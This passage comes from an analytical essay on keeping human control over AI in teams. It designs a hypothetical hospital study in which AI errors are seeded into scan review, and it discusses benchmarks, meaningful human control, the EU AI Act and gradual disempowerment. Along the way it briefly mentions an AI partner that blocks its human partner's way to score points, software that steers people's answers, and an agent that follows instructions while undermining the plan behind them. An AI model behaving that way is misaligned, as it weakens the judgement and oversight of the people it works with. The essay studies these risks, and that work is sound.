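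Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that shifting effort from one skill to another becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". They recommend auditing doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work or simulations with the AI off. If the AI does find more adenomas, doctors who practise on patients without it will miss some, which is a reason to prefer simulations.

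People may also give up a skill on purpose. An accountant who lets software do the bookkeeping to spend more time advising clients is making a reasonable choice, as long as they know what they are giving up and could relearn it. The consultants in Wiles and colleagues' trial were less able to make that choice well, because using ChatGPT led them to overestimate what it could do.

Never acquiring a skill is harder to judge than losing one, as those consultants show. They could do more with ChatGPT than before, so they had gained options compared with their own past. But a consultant who can't do the statistics alone may be unable to tell a sound analysis from a plausible wrong one, and then has little control over whether the client gets good advice. The same is true of junior engineers who can produce working code with an assistant but can't find the errors in it.

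A profession can gradually lose a skill without any of its members losing it. Doctors who trained before AI can check its findings against what they learned to see without it. If their trainees learn only with the AI, before-and-after tests of each trainee would show steady improvement. But once the older doctors retire, a hospital could have every scan reviewed by someone who wouldn't notice if an update made the software worse.

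## How should a team be tested, and how much human control is enough?

Before a faulty AI update ever happens, a hospital can test whether its staff would notice one. Suppose the AI helps reviewers sort scans into urgent and routine. As in the 1,000-case example, the AI is right 90% of the time, and reviewers working alone are right 70%. The hospital can test the reviewers on old scans whose correct answers it now knows.

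Researchers randomly assign the reviewers to three groups. One group works without AI. Another uses an informing version of the software, which shows the AI's answer and the evidence for it. The third uses a steering version, which shows the same answer and evidence but prefills the answer and requires anyone who changes it to type a reason. The researchers also score the AI alone by running it on every scan before the study, and they keep its answers fixed so that no reviewer can influence them.

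Comparing the teams with the group without AI shows how much the AI adds, and comparing them with the AI alone shows how much the people add. Both versions give the same information, so a difference in results between them must come from the steering or from chance.

### Running the study

**Timetable for each reviewer (invented example)**

| Stage | Cases | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| Before the AI | 100 | Everyone works alone and records their goals and the kinds of influence they would accept |
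| Main stage | 400 | For four weeks, people work alone, with the informing version or with the steering version |
| Withdrawal | 120 | Everyone works alone |
| Disclosure | 10 | People learn how their version worked and answer ten earlier cases again |
| Debriefing | – | Researchers reveal the scores and the seeded errors |

The withdrawal test comes before the disclosure test because people who learn that the software steered them may work differently. People learn nothing about the steering by working alone, so the withdrawal test affects the disclosure test less. They learn their scores last. Researchers should report the first 20 withdrawal cases separately, to allow for readjustment to working alone.

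The group without AI also shows how much people would have learned without the software.

For every case, the software should log everything it displayed, the evidence the person opened, the time they took and their final answer. It should also log changes that people started but abandoned, because someone who begins to override the AI and gives up when asked for a reason would otherwise look like someone who agreed with it. A random half of each AI group should give a first answer before seeing the AI's. Once a week, everyone should rate separately whether the software did what they wanted and whether they felt they were deciding.

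Ten of the 400 cases are tests. For these, researchers choose scans that people nearly always get right alone, then randomly pick five on which the AI will show the wrong answer. If the scans were hard, a person's mistake might have nothing to do with the AI. The AI's wrong answers should include both urgent scans marked routine and routine scans marked urgent. The first 100 cases contain no tests, so that people can settle into their usual habits.

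The same ten cases give a better estimate of causal share, because chance determines whether the AI's answer is right. If people accept all the right answers and reject 35% of the wrong ones, their share is about 0.67. If they reject 20% of the wrong ones, it is about 0.47. Both figures are much higher than they would be in ordinary work, where the AI is wrong far less often, so researchers should use them only to compare the two versions.

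### How many people?

Suppose the main outcome is the share of seeded errors that people reject, and the researchers want to detect a fall from 35% with the informing version to 20% with the steering version. If each person meets one seeded error, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.16) / 0.0225 ≈ 136.

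The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Showing each person more errors reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who rejects one error is more likely to reject the next. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.2 and each person sees *m* errors, the number of people needed is *n* × [1 + 0.2(*m* − 1)]/*m*, where *n* is the number needed when each person sees one error.

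**People needed in each group (invented example)**

| Seeded errors per person | People per group |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 136 |
| 5 | 49 |
| 10 | 38 |
| 20 | 33 |

Five errors per person seems a good compromise. Ten would reduce each group by only 11 more people and make everyone warier. If one in ten people drops out, the study needs 55 people per group, or 165 in all. A smaller hospital could have each reviewer use both versions in random order, though habits from the first would carry over to the second.

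### Seeding errors without harming anyone

The driving study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) used simulated failures in much the same way. It put 24 people in a simulated car that would hit a motorcyclist during every automated drive unless they intervened. Participants gave written consent and could withdraw at any time. The researchers told them that the automation might cause collisions, but not when. This is a reasonable way to limit the deception, but the warning and a failure in every two-minute drive probably made people more alert than they would be on the road.

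In live work, a seeded error should never reach a patient. The hospital can mix old scans into the queue and identify each one as a test as soon as the reviewer has answered. Reviewers should agree to this beforehand, and their managers shouldn't see individual results. Test cases shouldn't be used in an emergency department, where time spent on one could delay a real patient's care, or in any system that might act on the wrong answer before someone can stop it.

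Even a test that causes no direct harm can make a team less accurate. Suppose that reviewers who learn of the seeded errors start to accept 90% of right advice instead of 95%. In the 1,000-case example, only the AI is right in 260 cases, so the team would lose 13 right answers unless the reviewers also began to reject more wrong advice.

Reviewers also need to consent to being steered. They should know beforehand that some versions may influence how they answer, and they should be able to withdraw their data once they learn how the influence worked.

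### Reading the results

Suppose people using the informing version accept 85% of right advice and reject 35% of wrong advice, while people using the steering version accept 95% and reject 20%. If people's errors are independent of the AI's, the informed teams score 88.4% and the steered teams 90.1%. A hospital that looked only at these scores would choose the steering version.

Whether that is a good choice depends on the AI's accuracy, *q*. Steering helps when only the AI is right and hurts when only the person is, so its effect on the score is

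0.10 × 0.3*q* − 0.15 × 0.7(1 − *q*).

This is positive only if *q* is above about 78%. If an update lowered the AI's accuracy to 60%, the steered teams would score 64.7%, the informed teams 67.1%, and people working alone 70%.

**Ways to read the same high team score**

| Causal share | Seeded errors | Skill without the AI | Other findings | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rejects most | Steady | Few revise after disclosure | The person follows a good AI and can still correct it |
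| Low | Rejects few | Falling | Opens little evidence | The score depends on the AI, and so does the person |
| Low | Rejects few | Steady | Opens little evidence | The person could catch errors but isn't looking |
| Low | Rejects few | Steady | Opens the evidence | The person looks, but the AI's answer sways them |
| Low | Tries to reject most | Steady | Many abandoned changes | The person has the judgement but not the power |
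| Low | Rejects most | Falling | – | The person catches easy errors but may be missing harder ones |
| Low | Rejects most | Steady | Many revise after disclosure | The person controls the answers but rejects the influence |
| High | Rejects most | Steady | Also rejects much right advice | The person overrides too freely |

A low causal share appears in seven of the eight rows, from the most reassuring to the most worrying, so it means little by itself. Researchers should decide what counts as "few" or "falling" before they see the data. Otherwise, a company that wants to sell the steering version could choose the most favorable interpretation.

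### Tests of the AI, the task and the human

Existing instruments don't test whole teams in this way. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests only the AI. It uses a language model to generate 3,000 messages from imaginary users, 500 for each of six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Another model scores the assistant's reply to each message by deducting points from ten. For example, an assistant loses seven points if it gives the complete solution to a student who asked for guidance but not the answer.

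Across 25 models, average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on value manipulation, which tested whether an assistant would respect odd priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than money. Scores didn't reliably improve with newer models. Some versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. (Developers have since replaced all of these models.)

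The benchmark can show that an assistant tends to make decisions for people, but not whether anyone loses agency as a result. It also lowers an assistant's score for making an important decision that the user explicitly asked it to make, which is a problem if people can delegate without losing agency. Human raters disagreed considerably about how to score replies. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency, a leaderboard or a target.

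The Human Agency Scale rates tasks from H1, where an AI agent does the task alone, to H5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 844 tasks by 52 AI experts and 1,500 workers who do those tasks. For 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary, and for 26.9% the two groups chose the same level.

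Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' ratings as how involved the workers want to be. But the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so some workers may have been judging what AI could do. The experts' ratings date from early 2025, when agents could do much less. The scale can help a hospital decide what kind of software to build, but a higher level isn't better, so it can't be used to score a team.

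AHA Labs' *Protect Decisions that are Yours to Make* describes a planned pilot that would study both the AI and the human. Researchers would first ask professionals which types of decision they use AI for. They would then test how often models make errors, or encourage people to give up control, under conditions known to impair human judgement, such as time pressure. Separately, participants would share their everyday conversations with AI and fill in a short daily questionnaire, which would show how often people give up control in practice. The researchers would combine these findings into one measure of risk for each type of decision.

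### One number or several?

There is a good case for a single agency index. A manager comparing five versions of a program, or a regulator following 200 hospitals, can't easily rank them from tables of eight measures. The team score is already one number, and people who have to choose quickly may ignore anything more complicated. AHA Labs hopes organisations will be able to compare themselves with a global standard.

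Averaging a reviewer's success rates at each step can hide a complete loss of control. Suppose a reviewer checks 50% of the AI's errors, recognises 80% of the errors they check, and succeeds in changing 90% of the answers they recognise as wrong. The average is 73%. But the reviewer corrects an error only if all three steps succeed, so they correct 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the AI's errors. If the software stopped accepting changes, the reviewer would correct nothing, but the average would still be 43%.

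Multiplying works here because the three steps follow one another. No similar formula covers skill or endorsement, so someone would have to decide how many points of lost skill equal one point of endorsement. That choice could determine which software scores highest.

AHA Labs' proposed index has a different problem, because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent small loss the same score. The index is an expected value, which multiplies how likely a harm is by how bad it is, so a 1% chance of a harm rated 100 and a 50% chance of a harm rated 2 both come to 1. It counts both kinds of harm, as AHA Labs intends, but the total alone doesn't show which kind a team faces.

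The better option is to set a minimum for each measure and report them all. A hospital that needs one headline number could use the 36%, as long as it explains that this is the rate at which people correct the AI's errors, not a measure of agency as a whole.

### Meaningful human control

Setting those minimums requires some idea of how much control is enough. The best-known standard is meaningful human control, which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions for it:

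- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Good results don't guarantee tracking. In one of their examples, an image classifier distinguishes wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It does well until it is given a photograph of a husky in snow. Scan software that identified urgent cases by the ward they came from would have the same fault, though its team's score might be excellent.

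Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control either, since that person may only press a button when a light comes on. Even someone with a large effect on the outcome may not understand the system. The people who understand the system's limits may also not be the ones who accept responsibility for its mistakes. For example, developers may know that their software misses rare tumours but think catching them is the reviewers' job, while the reviewers accept that job but overestimate the software. Nobody then meets both parts of the tracing condition.

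Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can control a system without approving each of its actions. For example, a commander could control a weapon by understanding it and deciding where to use it. Douer and Meyer extend their criticism of empty human roles to broad policies of meaningful human control. But their measure covers only decisions made while the system is running. A hospital that carefully tests its software and limits what the software can do has exercised control, even if its reviewers then have a causal share of zero.

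The reviewers themselves may still have lost control, because meaningful human control requires only that someone is in control, and that person may be outside the team. The theory doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track, and they could be those of designers, managers or legislators. The cooking agent serves its designers' aim of scoring more points, and its designers may understand it well. It could therefore meet both conditions while blocking its partner's way, unless we count the partner's wishes among the relevant reasons.

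*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the tracking condition more demanding. It argues that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just to whatever motivates them. An AI partner that changed what people wanted and then gave it to them would fail that test. The paper also notes that a system can track the reasons closest to an action perfectly yet miss more distant ones, as when an agent carries out every instruction but undermines the plan behind them.

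### Attempts to measure it

*Meaningful human control* (2021) restates the two conditions for teams of humans and AI and gives four properties that are more practical. The system should have clear limits on where it operates. The human and the AI should have compatible pictures of each other and the situation. The human should have the ability and authority to control the system. Each of the system's actions should be linked to someone who is aware of their responsibility.

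George and colleagues turned the last three into questions for their drivers, such as whether they had enough control and whether the car understood their intentions. They predicted 15 links between these ratings and how people drove, and found one. Drivers felt less understood when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. The result is strong enough to remain significant after correcting for 15 tests. But the car followed a recorded path and had no understanding of the driver's intentions, so the rating measured whether the path happened to suit the driver.

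Drivers who felt more in control also reacted later to the failures, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. That result would not be statistically significant after the same correction, and the study had only 24 participants, but it is another reason not to use people's sense of control as the standard.

Other attempts rely more on what the system or the person does. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes tracking as how well the car's behaviour matches people's reasons at several levels, from obeying traffic rules and getting home to overtaking and steering. A car could get its driver home but still fail to track the driver's reasons if it changed lanes more roughly than the driver wanted.

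Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a robot that is supposed to leave moral decisions to a human, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to save a victim. If the robot wrongly keeps such a decision, the human scores a hit by taking it back and a miss by leaving it with the robot. This measure is useful because it counts only interventions that matter. So far it is only a proposal, which the researchers discussed with five experts. The experts stressed that outcomes need to be interpreted in light of the reasons behind them. None of these attempts sets a minimum passing score.

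### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal standard. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in employment, education and law enforcement. As Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce the text, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
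- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

These requirements concern what people are able to do rather than what they do. A hospital could comply even if its reviewers rejected only 20% of wrong advice, and the article doesn't specify how many errors they should catch. Being aware of over-reliance also doesn't prevent it, just as the banner warning people about a flattering chatbot didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. The article does set a number for one use, remote biometric identification (such as face recognition in a crowd), where at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

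Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation that postponed it took effect on July 27. The delay covers the part of the Act that includes Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. So for now, hospitals and employers in the EU don't have to meet this standard.

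Moon and Boudreaux propose setting a minimum level of human participation in decisions in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They want policymakers to consider how many humans a decisive coalition must include, based on what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

In the earlier committee of three humans and two AIs, every majority already includes a human, so requiring at least one human on the winning side would change nothing. Requiring at least two would stop one human and both AIs from outvoting the other two humans. But neither side would win such a vote, so the committee would also need a way to settle deadlocks.

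A human who approves everything counts towards either minimum. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which depends on keeping people with the necessary expertise. This test would be harder to pass just by having someone sign off on decisions. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says he and Moon are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions. He suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles.

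### Is less control acceptable when results are better?

If the steering version does raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, it gives about 17 more right answers in 1,000 scans, and some of those will be for urgent cases that would otherwise have waited. A hospital that kept the informing version to protect its reviewers' agency would be asking patients to accept more errors. If the reviewers knew how the steering worked and chose it anyway, it seems to wrong no one. The workers Shao and colleagues surveyed favoured automating 46.1% of their tasks, even after considering the risk to their jobs.

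I find this convincing as far as it goes, but "

better results" describes the AI as it performs now. Steering pays only while the AI is right more than 78% of the time, and the hospital needs someone who would notice if it fell below that. Delegation also affects people who never chose it. Reviewers who join later inherit the software, and may never acquire the skill they would need to refuse it.

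Boudreaux warns that millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could leave no human really deciding anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that people influence institutions partly through votes and purchases, and partly because institutions need people to function. As AI replaces human work, both could weaken, even if each replacement improves results.

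*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better AI reduces the general knowledge that a community shares. Good decisions require this knowledge as well as knowledge of the particular situation. People add to the shared knowledge when they make an effort to learn, and accurate AI gives them less reason to make that effort. According to Stone Center's summary of the model, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but with very accurate AI agents the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit.

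These arguments concern whole societies, and the evidence for them is mostly theoretical. They also don't show that a human should approve every scan. A reviewer who approves everything learns little, and the hospital could easily do without them. If the worry is that people will lose knowledge and influence, the minimum should be set for their skill and their power to intervene.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the view that letting a machine control life and death is wrong in principle, however advanced it is. Citizens may also feel entitled to have humans make their laws, even if an AI would make better ones. Showing that the AI is more accurate doesn't answer this kind of objection. But the objection is much less persuasive for sorting scans, where patients mainly want the right answer.

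For the hospital, a useful minimum could take fairly little work. Suppose 20 reviewers each answer 10 scans a week before seeing the AI's answer. If they are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree with it on about 68 of the 200 scans each week, give or take 7. If a faulty update lowers the AI's accuracy to 70%, the expected number rises to 84, and the hospital would probably notice within two weeks. But if the reviewers have lost their skill and are guessing, they will disagree with the AI on about 100 scans a week however accurate it is, so the hospital will learn nothing about the AI's accuracy from their answers.
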